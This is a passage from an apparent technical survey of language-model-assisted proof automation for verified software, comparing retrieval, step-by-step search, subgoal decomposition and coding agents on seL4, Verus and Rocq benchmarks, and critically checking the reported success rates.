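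The differences between models are better evidence on whether the stall comes from the models or from how people use them. On P1 and P2 together, PROMISE proved 81 more lemmas than five single-shot attempts with Qwen, 69 more with GPT-3.5-turbo and only 25 more with GPT-4.1. On P2 with GPT-4.1, it proved two fewer lemmas than Rango. PROMISE also did worse with GPT-4.1 than with either of the weaker models. Ahn and colleagues suggest that PROMISE's detailed prompt kept the stronger model from finding a better approach. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but all three were old or small by April 2026, and the results give no reason to expect the same advantage with the best models of that time.

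### Retrieval in Verus projects

Better evidence that retrieval can make a large difference comes from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The programmer adds hints to the code, such as assertions, loop invariants and calls to lemmas, and Verus translates everything into logical formulas for an automatic solver. There is no list of tactics to write and no proof state to inspect. The solver handles many small steps that a tactic script would have to spell out, so supplying the right facts may be a larger part of the remaining work. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about seL4, where retrieval might help less.

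In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 359 functions and lemmas from three repositories, removed their proofs and left the supporting lemmas in place. Their system, KVerus, proved 183 of them using Claude Sonnet 4. Without retrieval, the same model proved 16, even with Verus's error messages and up to ten rounds of correction. A task counted as proved if any of three runs succeeded.

KVerus builds a graph of which items use which others and follows it up to three links from the target, so the prompt includes definitions that the target depends on only indirectly. It finds lemmas by searching plain-English descriptions, which a language model writes in advance because many project lemmas have no comments. For one uncommented lemma about ranges of memory addresses, the model wrote that a quantity called the guard level is always between 1 and 4. When Verus rejects a proof, KVerus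 looks up the relevant part of the Verus documentation before asking for a correction. Liu and colleagues tested the system with each of these sources removed.

| Version of KVerus | MathSpec-Bench (104 tasks) | Memory Allocator (89 tasks) | CortenMM (166 tasks) | All (359 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81 | 50 | 52 | 183 |
| Without the dependency graph | 42 | 50 | 10 | 102 |
| Without the lemma search | 63 | 51 | 7 | 121 |
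| Without the Verus documentation | 75 | 2 | 22 | 99 |

Proofs in CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas operating system kernel, call almost 14 lemmas on average. KVerus lost most of its successes there when it lacked either the dependency graph or the lemma search, which is the clearest evidence that following dependencies matters. In the memory allocator, neither made a real difference, and nearly all the successes depended on the documentation. Part of KVerus's lead over the baseline therefore comes from teaching the model a language that changes often, rather than from finding facts about the project.

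Outside the benchmark, Asterinas's developers accepted KVerus's proofs for 23 previously unverified CortenMM functions. Where KVerus failed on CortenMM's state transitions, Liu and colleagues found faults in the specifications, which retrieval could not have fixed.

A simpler search produced smaller gains. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) introduces RVBench, a benchmark built from 755 proofs in four Verus projects. Its system, RagVerus, uses embeddings to select up to three similar functions with their proofs, along with definitions and lemmas that may be relevant, and gives them to GPT-4o. With at most four model calls per task, GPT-4o completed 153 tasks with retrieval and 111 without it. (The 27 percent improvement in the abstract matches the result for VeriSMo alone, the largest of the four projects.)

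| Tasks | Number | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof calls no lemmas | 82 | 17 | 34 |
| Proof calls lemmas, VeriSMo | 331 | 52 | 52 |
| Proof calls lemmas, other projects | 342 | 42 | 67 |

Retrieval doubled the success rate on proofs that don't call any lemmas, presumably because the examples showed GPT-4o how to write Verus. It helped much less with proofs that call lemmas, and in VeriSMo it didn't help with them at all. Zhong and Si observed that similar-looking tasks often needed different lemmas, and that some needed more lemmas than the search could return.

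Zhong and Si also varied the retrieved material on 129 tasks from IronKV, a distributed database. The model completed 21 tasks without retrieval and 27 with it. It completed only 18 with random material and 16 when all the material came from IronKV, which supports He and colleagues' warning that weak retrieval can do harm. When Zhong and Si replaced the list of possibly relevant items with the signatures of the lemmas that the human proof calls, the model completed only 22 tasks. They conclude that a model also needs to see related definitions and how people use the lemmas. Differences of five or six tasks are small, but in Xin and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro also failed on many theorems when its prompt already contained the right premises.

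## Searching step by step with the prover in the loop

Even with the right lemmas in its prompt, a model that writes a whole proof must predict what each tactic will do. In step-by-step search, the proof assistant runs each tactic and returns the result before the model generates the next one.

The toy model from earlier shows how much this could save. If a proof has 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, about one whole proof in 800 is correct, so single-shot generation needs about 800 proofs, or 24,000 steps. If a checker could confirm each step immediately, the model would need 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries per step, or about 38 in total. In general, for a proof of n steps, each right with probability q, the expected number of steps generated falls from n/qⁿ to n/q. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves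 this for strings of n random bits with one correct answer, where the number falls from n·2ⁿ to 2n.

Their result assumes a perfect check of whether a partial answer can still be completed. Isabelle checks only whether a tactic runs. If the goal is "A or B" and only B is true, Isabelle accepts a tactic that commits the proof to A, which cannot be proved. Suppose Isabelle accepts 80 percent of the proposed steps, but one accepted step in 20 leads to a dead end like this. A run of 30 accepted steps then avoids every dead end only 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰), and the expected number of tries rises from 38 to about 175.

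That is still far below 24,000, but the problem gets worse with length. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) warn that seemingly harmless errors in a learned checker can add up to complete failure over a long answer. They propose a method that sometimes backtracks. Proof search programs keep a tree of states for the same reason.

### The search as an algorithm

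The system that He and colleagues built for seL4 uses small models, because it needs a great many suggestions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral-7B on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took next, which they obtained by replaying human proofs in Isabelle. The training data therefore includes the proof states that the scripts leave out. To prove a new theorem, the program starts from the initial state and repeats a loop:

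1. Choose up to five unexplored states with the highest scores. Show the model each state, without the history that led to it, and ask for 128 candidate next steps.
2. Run every candidate in Isabelle. If one leaves no goals, the proof is complete.
3. Repair the rejected candidates and run the repaired versions.
4. Discard new states that have a counterexample or duplicate another state.
5. Score the remaining states and add them to the tree.

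If the budget runs out, the program passes the 16 highest-scoring states to Sledgehammer.

The repairs follow simple rules. When a tactic does not apply, the program combines the lemmas cited in that tactic with each of the 12 most common tactics. When a name does not exist, the program tries the most similarly spelled names among 128 facts that seem relevant to the goal. On 77 theorems, every step the model first proposed was invalid, so the search would have ended at once without repairs. Repairs led to proofs of 19 of these theorems.

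To find counterexamples, the program uses two Isabelle tools. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick looks for a small finite case in which the goal is false. A theorem about signed overflow illustrates the filtering. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so adding 100 and 100 gives −56. The theorem gives a test for such errors in the sum of two numbers x and y. The test uses XOR to mark the bits where the sum differs from x, then the bits where it differs from y, and keeps only the bits marked both times. The machine's sum is correct exactly when the top bit, which holds the sign, is not one of these. For 100 + 100, the top bit is marked both times because the sum is negative and both numbers are positive.

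The model proposed 8,445 steps for this theorem. Of these, 44.2 percent led to duplicate states, and 52.3 percent of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left about 2,250 to explore. That many counterexamples is unusual, since the program found an average of only 1.3 per theorem. Concrete numbers are easy to test, but most statements about the kernel's state are probably much harder. He and colleagues report that counterexample detection saved effort but did not directly raise the success rate.

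The score of a state depends on how probable the model considered the steps leading to it:

score(s_L) = [log p(a₀ | s₀) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1})] / L^α.

Here a₀, …, a_{L−1} are the steps that lead from the initial state s₀ to s_L, and p(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to step a in state s. By default α is 1, so the score is an average. Two steps with probability 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −1.39 and an average of −0.69. Five steps with probability 0.6 each have a total of −2.55 and an average of −0.51, so averaging ranks the longer path first even though its total is lower. The formula does not measure how close a state is to a finished proof, so a long series of routine steps can outrank an unusual step that the proof needs.

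### How Sledgehammer works

Sledgehammer passes a goal to automatic provers, programs that search for a complete proof without human guidance. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes its six components. A relevance filter selects facts from the available libraries, and a translator rewrites them and the goal in the simpler logic that the provers use. Several provers then run in parallel. When one finds a proof, a fourth component repeats the search with fewer facts to see which ones the proof needs. The last two turn the result into an Isabelle command and try alternatives to find the fastest.

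In their example, the filter selects 512 facts, a prover called E finds a proof that uses three, and minimisation reduces these to two. Sledgehammer then suggests a call to `metis`, a prover built into Isabelle, which proves the goal from the two facts in 23 milliseconds. Isabelle's kernel checks every inference that `metis` makes, so nobody has to trust E.

The filter resembles the word searches used in retrieval. *Hammering Away*, Sledgehammer's user guide (Blanchette, 2025), describes the traditional filter, MePo, which scores a fact by the number of constants it shares with the goal and gives more weight to unusual ones. MePo then looks for facts related to those it has already chosen. By default, Sledgehammer combines MePo with a second filter that learns from earlier proofs. The selection doesn't have to be very precise, because automatic provers can cope with hundreds of irrelevant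 facts. Blanchette and colleagues let the filter select 2,048 facts.

Sledgehammer is good at short proofs that combine a handful of lemmas, and Blanchette advises users to simplify the goal before they call the tool. A tree search can do this for them. For example, `same_object_as_commute` is the lemma that if one capability refers to the same object as another, the reverse also holds. The trained model split the proof into cases by the kind of capability and simplified them, and Sledgehammer proved the remaining cases.

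### Results on seL4

He and colleagues tested the system on theorems from the FVEL collection that they had not used for training. Some came from three sessions missing from the training data altogether, including SysInit, which concerns system setup.

| Method | All test theorems | Unseen sessions |
|---|---|---|
| *Selene*'s single-shot method, with GPT-4o | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| FVEL's method, with Mistral-7B trained to write whole proofs | 7.8% | 4.5% |
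| Isabelle's common automatic tactics | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Full system with Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| Full system with Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 69.8% |

The published counts imply slightly lower rates for the full system, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Sledgehammer, which contains no language model, proved more than five times as many theorems as either method that writes whole proofs. The low scores of those methods are therefore poor evidence that the theorems were hard.

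Mistral-7B proved 7.8 percent of the theorems when trained to write whole proofs, and 59.8 percent when trained to write single steps and used in the tree search without Sledgehammer. The model and the source of the training proofs were essentially the same, so most of the difference must come from how He and colleagues trained and used the model. That includes using much more computing, since the search could run tens of thousands of tactics on a difficult theorem.

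Sledgehammer did equally well on the unseen sessions, so those theorems were probably no harder overall. The trained models did worse there, presumably because they had seen no proofs from those sessions, but still proved well over half of the theorems.

Success fell as the human proofs became longer, to about 20 percent for the 393 theorems with proofs of more than ten lines. As a result, the 77.6 percent of theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2 percent of the human proof lines. In *Selene*, GPT-4 proved none of the longest procedural lemmas at the first attempt, so the 20 percent success rate on long proofs is still a clear advance.

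The search can also find a way around a missing premise. The lemma `hv_inv_ex` means that a condition which holds before the kernel handles a memory fault still holds if the handler ends with an exception. The one-line human proof uses five lemmas about the functions involved. The system used none of them. It unfolded definitions and proved the result in 29 steps, including four where the model proposed an intermediate condition. Isabelle accepts both proofs, but people would probably find the longer one harder to maintain.

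### Separating search, knowledge and automation

To find out which parts of the system mattered, He and colleagues tested it on 200 random theorems. They started with DeepSeek v3.2, a large general-purpose model without special training on seL4, and added parts one at a time.

| Version | Success rate | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% | 11 |
| DeepSeek with tree search | 12.5% | 25 |
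| DeepSeek with tree search and retrieval | 33.0% | 66 |
| DeepSeek with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% | 104 |
| Trained model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% | 140 |

Search alone added only 14 theorems. Checking each step helps a model that often proposes good steps. But if a proof needs a lemma whose name DeepSeek does not know, q is close to zero at that step and n/q is enormous. This is even clearer with the small models. Before training, Mistral-7B proved 0.0 percent of theorems with tree search and Qwen3-1.7B proved 0.1 percent. Training raised these rates to 59.8 and 57.1 percent.

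Retrieval produced the largest single gain, 41 theorems. It used BM25 to find earlier proof steps whose proof states shared names with the current one, and MePo to choose premises. Both methods rely on shared names and don't trace everything a definition depends on, so they are close to what Ahn and colleagues call shallow. Their claim that retrieval by textual similarity fails to supply what is missing is therefore too strong. The claim may still hold for searches based only on the original statement, because the retrieval here used the current state at each step.

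The best version put no retrieved material in the model's prompt. Its model had learned seL4's lemma names and common proof steps in training, which suggests that the general model mainly lacked knowledge of the project. Training supplied that knowledge better than retrieval did on seL4, but a new project doesn't have 26,000 finished proofs to learn from.

The table does not show what each part would contribute if the parts were added in a different order. Sledgehammer alone proves about 40 percent of the whole test collection, which would be about 80 of these 200 theorems, so many of the 104 proofs in the fourth row may not have needed DeepSeek. The last row also makes two changes at once, replacing DeepSeek with the trained model and removing retrieval. Still, a small model trained on the project beat a much larger general model that had both search and retrieval, so the choice of model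 matters as well as the method.

### Why searches fail

He et al. recorded 7.77 million attempted steps on 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, or about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 69.8 percent of these steps. Of the rejected steps, 61 percent cited a lemma, tactic or constant that did not exist in scope, and 18 percent used a tactic that did not fit the goal.

Unknown names were also a leading cause of failure for GPT-4 in *Selene*, but they matter less in a search, where a wrong name wastes one candidate instead of ruining the whole proof. Even if the model recalls a necessary name only once in 500 attempts, a search that reaches the right state and tries 128 candidates there has a 23 percent chance of including it. The 61 percent therefore measures wasted effort, not the share of failures caused by missing names.

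Most failed searches also went deep. Of 451 failures on the other two test sets, only 17 stopped within the first ten steps, and 326 went beyond 30. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the searches were making real progress until the budget ran out, and they conclude that the system needs longer-range planning as well as better premises.

However, depth may be a poor measure of progress. By their figures, fewer than half of the failures were on theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines. Many searches must therefore have gone deeper than the length of the human proof (counting a line as roughly one step) without finishing. Some of these searches were probably adding steps without making progress, since simplification tactics can often run without bringing a proof any closer, and a score based on averages does not penalise a path for being long.

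Another of their experiments supports this. They gave the system the first part of the human proof and asked it to finish. The success rate rose from 77.6 to only 79.2 percent with half of the lines, and to 86.0 percent with nine tenths. If the main problem were a missing plan, half of a correct proof should have helped more. The system could not finish 14 percent of the theorems even with nine tenths of the proof. Some of these proofs may be so short that the system received few lines or none, but the result suggests that single difficult steps also block the search.

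A few failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. On 23 of the 241 theorems, the program found a counterexample at some point in the search, and He and colleagues suggest that these theorems lost an assumption when researchers extracted them from seL4. But a counterexample to an intermediate state is weak evidence of this, because the signed-overflow theorem produced thousands of false states and was still provable.

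Step-by-step search can recover from thousands of wrong guesses, while single-shot generation can fail because of one uncorrected wrong guess. The search fails when the model doesn't propose a step that the proof needs, or when the program uses up its budget on states that don't lead to a proof.

### Splitting a proof into subgoals

He and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could split a theorem into intermediate statements, or *subgoals*, and leave the individual steps to small models. In the toy model with undetected dead ends, a 30-step proof took about 175 tries. Splitting the same proof into five lemmas of six steps each reduces the total to about 51, because a run at one lemma avoids every dead end 74 percent of the time and a dead end affects only that lemma. This assumes that someone has already found five true statements that imply the theorem and are easier to prove.

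Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, had a language model look for such statements. TLA+ is a language for describing distributed systems, and its proof system sends claims to automatic provers. If the provers cannot prove a claim directly, the model proposes simpler claims. The provers check that the new claims together imply the original one, and the program then repeats the process for each new claim.

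The method proved 10 to 13 of 26 theorems about distributed protocols, depending on the model. The same models proved at most 4 when they wrote whole proofs. But the automatic provers, with a simple rule for unfolding definitions, proved 10 without any language model, so decomposition added at most three. Decomposition did better than writing whole proofs partly because its output was more often syntactically valid. With GPT-5, for example, 87 percent of the proposed decompositions were valid, compared with 16 percent of the whole proofs. Some decompositions were useless, including one in which a proposed claim restated the theorem in another form.

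Stronger evidence comes from Rocq. In *Planning to Hammer*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for eight whole proofs that removing a certain node from a graph leaves its maximum degree unchanged. Like the human proof, all eight took the sensible approach of showing that the new maximum is neither larger nor smaller than the old one. All eight failed, and each cited two to five lemmas that did not exist. An invented name can thus stand for a lemma that the proof needs but nobody has written yet.

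Their system, QUARRY, has the model state such lemmas explicitly. Rocq checks that the theorem follows from them. A scoring formula favours sets in which even the hardest lemma looks easy enough for CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer. If CoqHammer cannot prove a lemma, QUARRY splits it again. The researchers tested several versions of QUARRY on 100 theorems from the project that contains the graph lemma.

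| Version | Theorems proved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 22 |
| QUARRY without CoqHammer | 23 |
| Either of these | 40 |
| QUARRY with CoqHammer at every level | 52 |

The combined system proved 12 more theorems than the two methods did separately, which suggests that decomposition turned some difficult goals into ones CoqHammer could prove. QUARRY still failed on proofs that required long sequences of rewriting and unfolding with no natural place to split.

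Subgoals can also be false. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split proofs about small Lean programs into lemmas, and random testing found a false lemma in 32 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark. The system proved 62.0 percent of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8 percent for the best tactic-by-tactic search, but its computing budget was different and probably larger. On one of the three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6 percent of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4 percent when GPT-5.2 Pro first split the tasks into lemmas.

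These experiments do not show how much decomposition would help on seL4, where engineers have already split most of the work into short lemmas. Decomposition seems most promising for theorems with long proofs. But more than half of the theorems that He and colleagues' system failed to prove had human proofs of ten lines or fewer, and many of those may need the right lemma or tactic more than further subgoals.

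## What the seL4 success rates measure

Reported success rates on seL4 range from under 10 percent to 77.6 percent, but ranking the methods by these rates may be misleading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare AutoReal's 51.67 percent with the 27.06 percent from *Selene* in their abstract, but admit later in the paper that a direct comparison is difficult.

*Selene*'s single-shot method shows how much a success rate depends on the test. With GPT-4, it proved 20.6 percent of the lemmas that Zhang, Lu and Duan had sampled. When He and colleagues ran it with the newer GPT-4o on lemmas from FVEL's collection, it proved 5.6 percent. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4.1 and proved 61 of 200 lemmas, or 30.5 percent. Proof length doesn't explain the 5.6 percent result, because about 41 percent of the lemmas in both *Selene* and FVEL have one-line or one-step proofs. If GPT-4o had matched GPT-4's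 success on one-line proofs, it would have scored about 17 percent from those lemmas alone. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap. In *Selene*, the five sample proofs come from the same length group as the target, which gives the model a hint about how long the answer should be.

The table compares the main tests. FVEL is the work of Lin and colleagues, and "tree search" is He and colleagues' system.

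| | *Selene* | FVEL | AutoReal | PROMISE | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 340 | 1,077 and 852 | 660 | 223 | About 2,800 |
| How chosen | Random within length groups, none over 20 lines | A random set, and three whole sessions | All theorems in one file from each of ten categories | 100 P1, 100 P2 and 23 P3 lemmas | FVEL's validation set and both test sets, minus invalid theorems |
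| Project facts supplied | None | None in the prompt | Those in the human proof | Proof patterns from similar goals, and names in scope | None in the prompt, but Sledgehammer searches the library |
| Model | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B, trained on seL4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on seL4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no extra training | Mistral-7B, trained on seL4 |
| Budget per theorem | 5 proofs | 1 proof | 256 proofs | About 30 model queries | 128 candidate steps per state, then Sledgehammer |
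| Counts as solved if | Isabelle accepts the proof in a separate session within ten minutes | Isabelle accepts the proof with the needed theorems loaded | Isabelle accepts the proof in the original file | The proof closes the goal and the whole theory builds | Isabelle accepts the proof |
| Success rate | 27.1% | 8.2% and 7.5% | 51.7% | 53.8% | 77.6% |

AutoReal and PROMISE have almost the same success rate with versions of the same small model, but under very different conditions. AutoReal's model had been trained on seL4 and was given the right premises. PROMISE's model had neither advantage, but nine tenths of its test lemmas came from the two easier levels. PROMISE also lists no C refinement proofs among its sources, and AutoReal did worst on these among the larger categories.

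Time limits also differ. He et al. give a limit of 120 minutes for all methods, yet their system took an average of 139 minutes per successful proof, and about a fifth of its successes took more than two hours. Either the limit did not apply to their system, or the paper measured the limit and the proof times differently. With a strict two-hour limit, the system would have proved about 63 percent of the theorems.

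### Counting theorems and counting lines

A success rate counts each theorem once, however long its proof. He and colleagues also report *proof-line coverage*, the share of all human proof lines that belong to the theorems a method proved. Their system covered 6,235 lines, or 36.2 percent. The human proofs average about 3 lines for the theorems it proved and about 16 for those it failed to prove.

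Suppose the printer queue project grows to ten lemmas with 100 lines of proof in total. Eight proofs have 2 lines each, one has 14 and one has 70. A model that proves only the eight short ones has a success rate of 80 percent but covers 16 percent of the lines. seL4 has a similar imbalance. One-step proofs account for 41.5 percent of the lemmas in FVEL's collection but only 6 percent of its 200,646 proof steps.

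Counting theorems instead of lines makes the tree search look closer to finishing the project than it is, and also understates its lead over simpler methods. The search proved about twice as many theorems as Sledgehammer and ten times as many as FVEL's method. Measured in lines, it proved 2.4 times as much as Sledgehammer and 23 times as much as FVEL's method.

The number of lines in a proof is still only a rough measure of effort. The human proof of `hv_inv_ex`, the lemma about memory faults, is one line long, but writing it required knowing which five lemmas to cite.

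### The effort-saving figure

He and colleagues' preprint claims that the system reduces expert effort by 71.1 percent. The final USENIX version raises this to 79.8 percent. The figure comes from the experiment in which the system received the first part of a human proof and had to finish it. If the system needs a fraction σ of the human lines, the saving for that theorem is 1 − σ, and if it fails even with nine tenths of the proof, the saving is zero. The average saving is

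η = Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) · (1 − σᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of theorems that the system can finish from a fraction σᵢ of the proof, and p₀ = 0. The preprint prints σᵢ where the final version has 1 − σᵢ, which gives no credit at all for theorems the system proved without help. With the completion rates in the final version, the preprint's formula gives 6.2 percent, nowhere near 71.1. The final formula does reproduce 79.8 percent.

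Of those 79.8 points, 77.6 come from theorems that the system proved alone, so the figure mostly restates the success rate. It also gives every theorem equal weight. If the model in the printer queue project could finish the 14-line proof once a person had written 7 lines, the formula would give a saving of 85 percent, although the person would still have to write 77 of the 100 lines.

The formula also assumes that every line of a proof takes the same effort, and that the person gets the first lines right on the first try. But people spend much of their time on approaches they later delete. They would also have to guess when to hand the proof over to the system, and then wait for an answer.

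The final version does not correct another discrepancy. In both versions, the printed success rates do not match the rates calculated from the reported numbers of theorems proved and not proved in each set.

| Set | Proved | Not proved | Rate from the counts | Printed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 788 | 241 | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Test (random) | 811 | 199 | 80.3% | 89.0% |
| Test (unseen sessions) | 568 | 252 | 69.3% | 69.8% |
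| All | 2,167 | 692 | 75.8% | 77.6% |

He and colleagues calculate the overall rate only over theorems that are "still valid", so they may have excluded some of the recorded failures. Excluding 67 failures would explain the overall figure but not the 89.0 percent on the random test set. Even if all 67 came from that set, its rate would be 86.0 percent.

The overall result is nearly the same whether one uses the counts or the printed rates. But the drop from the random test set to the unseen sessions is 11 points by the counts and 19 by the printed rates, and the size of this drop is important evidence of how much the system depends on having seen similar proofs.

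### Three kinds of leak

Every lemma in these tests already has a public proof, which can help a model in ways that would not carry over to new work.

A model may have seen the seL4 proof during pretraining on web text, even if the test lemmas were left out of its fine-tuning data. This probably had little effect on the small models' success rates, because they proved almost nothing before fine-tuning. Their results are weak evidence about GPT-4, however, because larger models can memorise far more.

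A near-identical lemma may also be available, as with `akernel_invs` in PROMISE. Zhang, Lu and Duan note that many seL4 lemmas are similar or even identical. When they added ten lines from the most similar passage in the project to GPT-4's prompt, its success rate on P2 rose from 7.7 to 14.4 percent. Such help is fair only if the similar lemma came before the one being proved.

Finally, an oracle context can contain parts of the answer. The list of premises in AutoReal's prompts identifies the few facts that matter out of thousands, and often suggests the approach as well. If the human proof is a single call to the simplifier with two facts, the list contains most of it. AutoReal's accepted proofs use an average of 6.0 tactics, lemmas and definitions, compared with 6.1 in the human versions, which is consistent with the model mostly assembling the parts it received.

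Zhang, Lu and Duan also tested GPT-4 with an oracle context, and the model's success rate rose from 41.7 to 52.5 percent on P1 and from 7.7 to 14.4 percent on P2. They describe the result as "a potential upper limit".

### Random and session-level splits

Lin and colleagues divided FVEL's collection in two ways. For the main test set, they chose individual lemmas at random, so more than 90% of a test lemma's neighbours are in the training set. A model may therefore train on the proof that an operation preserves one invariant, then be asked to prove that the same operation preserves the next. According to the dataset's documentation, some proofs may be very similar to others.

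The second test set consists of three whole sessions that Lin and colleagues held out: SysInit, SysInitExamples and LibTest. Its theorems are probably no harder than those in the random test set, although Lin and colleagues call it "test-hard". They say its lemmas have deeper dependencies, and He and colleagues repeat the claim. But in Lin and colleagues' own figures, its files have an average import depth of 31, compared with 74 for the random test set, and its proofs average 5.5 steps instead of 8.1. Sledgehammer was also equally successful on both sets.

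AutoReal's split falls between these two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues held out whole files and tested on every theorem in them, but left other files on the same topic in the training data.

A held-out session is closer to what an engineer faces when starting a new module, but it still shares tactics and naming habits with the rest of seL4. He and colleagues therefore also tested their seL4-trained system on four collections from outside the project. On a formal model of x86 processor instructions, it proved 65.1 percent of the theorems, while Sledgehammer proved 32.6 percent, a lead almost as large as on seL4. On the other three, which cover floating-point arithmetic, logic solvers and small C programs, its lead was only 7 to 10 percentage points. He and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to these theorems being well suited to automatic provers, but it may also mean that training on seL4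 helps less on unrelated material.

### What low similarity shows

Researchers often respond to concerns about memorisation by comparing generated proofs with the human ones. For instance, most of the accepted proofs in He and colleagues' evaluation of AutoReal differ from the original. They measured similarity in two ways. Sequence similarity depends on how many edits turn one proof into the other, and Jaccard similarity is the number of elements that two proofs share, divided by the number that occur in either. Both were low, and lower still for longer human proofs. Even among one- and two-line proofs, only 16.7 percent were identical to the original.

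These results make it unlikely that the models recited whole proofs, but a model may still have remembered the names of the facts that matter. Suppose a model proved `cap_swap_valid_objs` by using `unfold` on `cap_swap_def` and then calling `wpsimp` with `set_cap_valid_objs`. That proof would contain four tactics and facts, and the human proof contains five, not counting `done`. Only the two fact names appear in both proofs, out of seven distinct items in total, so the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.29 even if the model had remembered both names from the human proof.

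The comparison also covers only the human proof of the same lemma. A model could copy the proof of a similar lemma, or an older version of the same proof, and still get a low similarity score. To detect this, researchers would have to compare each generated proof with its closest match in the training data.

He and colleagues argue that memorised proofs would stay similar at any length. But a search that follows a memorised proof can diverge from it at any step, so longer proofs would differ more from the originals even if the model had memorised them. Identical short proofs are weak evidence of memorisation, because two people working separately might both write `by simp`. A cleaner test would use lemmas written after the model's training data was collected.

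### The lemma statements

In all five experiments, a person had already stated the lemma, and the model only had to prove it. Zhang, Lu and Duan acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out writing specifications. It also leaves out inventing the intermediate lemmas and invariants, which is part of the proof work.

The finished statement contains some results of that work. For example, `cap_swap_valid_objs` requires each capability to be allowed in the slot it moves to, a condition someone had to find before the lemma could be proved. The model also gets a statement that is almost certainly true, while an engineer may spend days trying to prove one that turns out to be false.

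A model also benefits from being able to use every earlier lemma in the project, including any it failed to prove itself. If a theorem needed ten new lemmas and a model proved each with probability 0.776, independently of the others, it would prove all ten only about 8 percent of the time. In the other cases, a person would have to prove the missing lemmas.

For these reasons, a success rate cannot be converted into person-years saved. The correctness proofs of seL4 took 11 person-years, which included finding the lemmas, arranging them, correcting false ones and writing the scripts. The five experiments tested only the script writing.

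## Coding agents that work inside the repository

A coding agent decides what to read and when to run Isabelle while it works on the proof. In the main experiments on seL4, researchers made those decisions in advance.

### The loop on one lemma

To prove `cap_swap_valid_objs`, an agent could start by searching the repository for the definition of `cap_swap`. The definition uses `set_cap`, so the agent would next look for lemmas about `set_cap`. It would read the proofs of neighbouring lemmas, notice that many use `wp`, and write a first attempt in the same style. If Isabelle rejected the attempt, the agent would read the error and the remaining goal. It would then find a lemma that fits the goal, or prove a small one itself, and run the corrected proof. These steps each help with a problem that a fixed prompt or a single attempt leaves unsolved.

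| Action | Problem with retrieval | Problem with single-shot generation |
|---|---|---|
| Open a definition, then the definitions it uses | A search returns a lemma without the definitions beneath it | The model guesses what a name means |
| Read how people proved nearby lemmas | Similar statements can need different proofs, so the first match may be a bad one | The model recalls outdated names |
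| Query the proof assistant for lemmas | A retrieved lemma may be out of scope | The model cites lemmas that don't exist |
| Compile the proof and read the error | The query becomes outdated as the goal changes | The model has to predict every proof state |
| Write a helper lemma | A new module has no similar proofs to retrieve | The proof needs a lemma that nobody has written |
| Revise only the failing part | | One small error ruins the whole proof |

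These actions reduce the problems but don't eliminate them. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's search tools still match names and text, so the model often has to guess a useful name before it can find the right lemma. Each search is as shallow as the retrieval that Ahn and colleagues criticise, but an agent can search again with a name it just found in a definition or an error message.

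*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run of such a loop in Rocq. The lemma comes from a C program and concerns an array whose elements must fit in 32 bits. One assumption covers all elements before position i, and another covers the element at i. The goal is to prove that the element at position i1 fits, where i1 is at most i. The agent, also called ProofCoder, first applied the assumption about earlier elements, which left it needing to prove that i1 is less than i. That doesn't follow, because the two may be equal. The agent went back and split the proof into two cases. Where i1 is less than i, it applied the same assumption as before. Where they are equal, it looked up the definition of `is_sint32`, which the other assumption used to state the bounds, unfolded it and finished with an arithmetic tactic.

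AutoRocq, an earlier agent from Tu, Zhao and colleagues' *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2026), failed on the same lemma. It found the same two cases and looked up the same definition, but it never unfolded the definition and spent the rest of its budget on other rewrites. AutoRocq had the fact it needed but didn't use it, just as Gemini 3 Pro often didn't use the right premises when they were in its prompt.

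### Aria and the Iris library

Kan, Kan and Ertel reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) that their system, Aria, had proved every lemma they gave it from four projects. The largest was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Its proofs have to account for every way threads can interleave, and a single difficult lemma can take an expert days. The other three were RustBelt, which uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library; reglang, which covers the theory of regular languages; and iris-lean, an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean.

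| Project | Lemmas proved | Accepted at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| iris-lean, three files | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

On reglang, earlier systems such as Rango had proved barely one theorem in eight.

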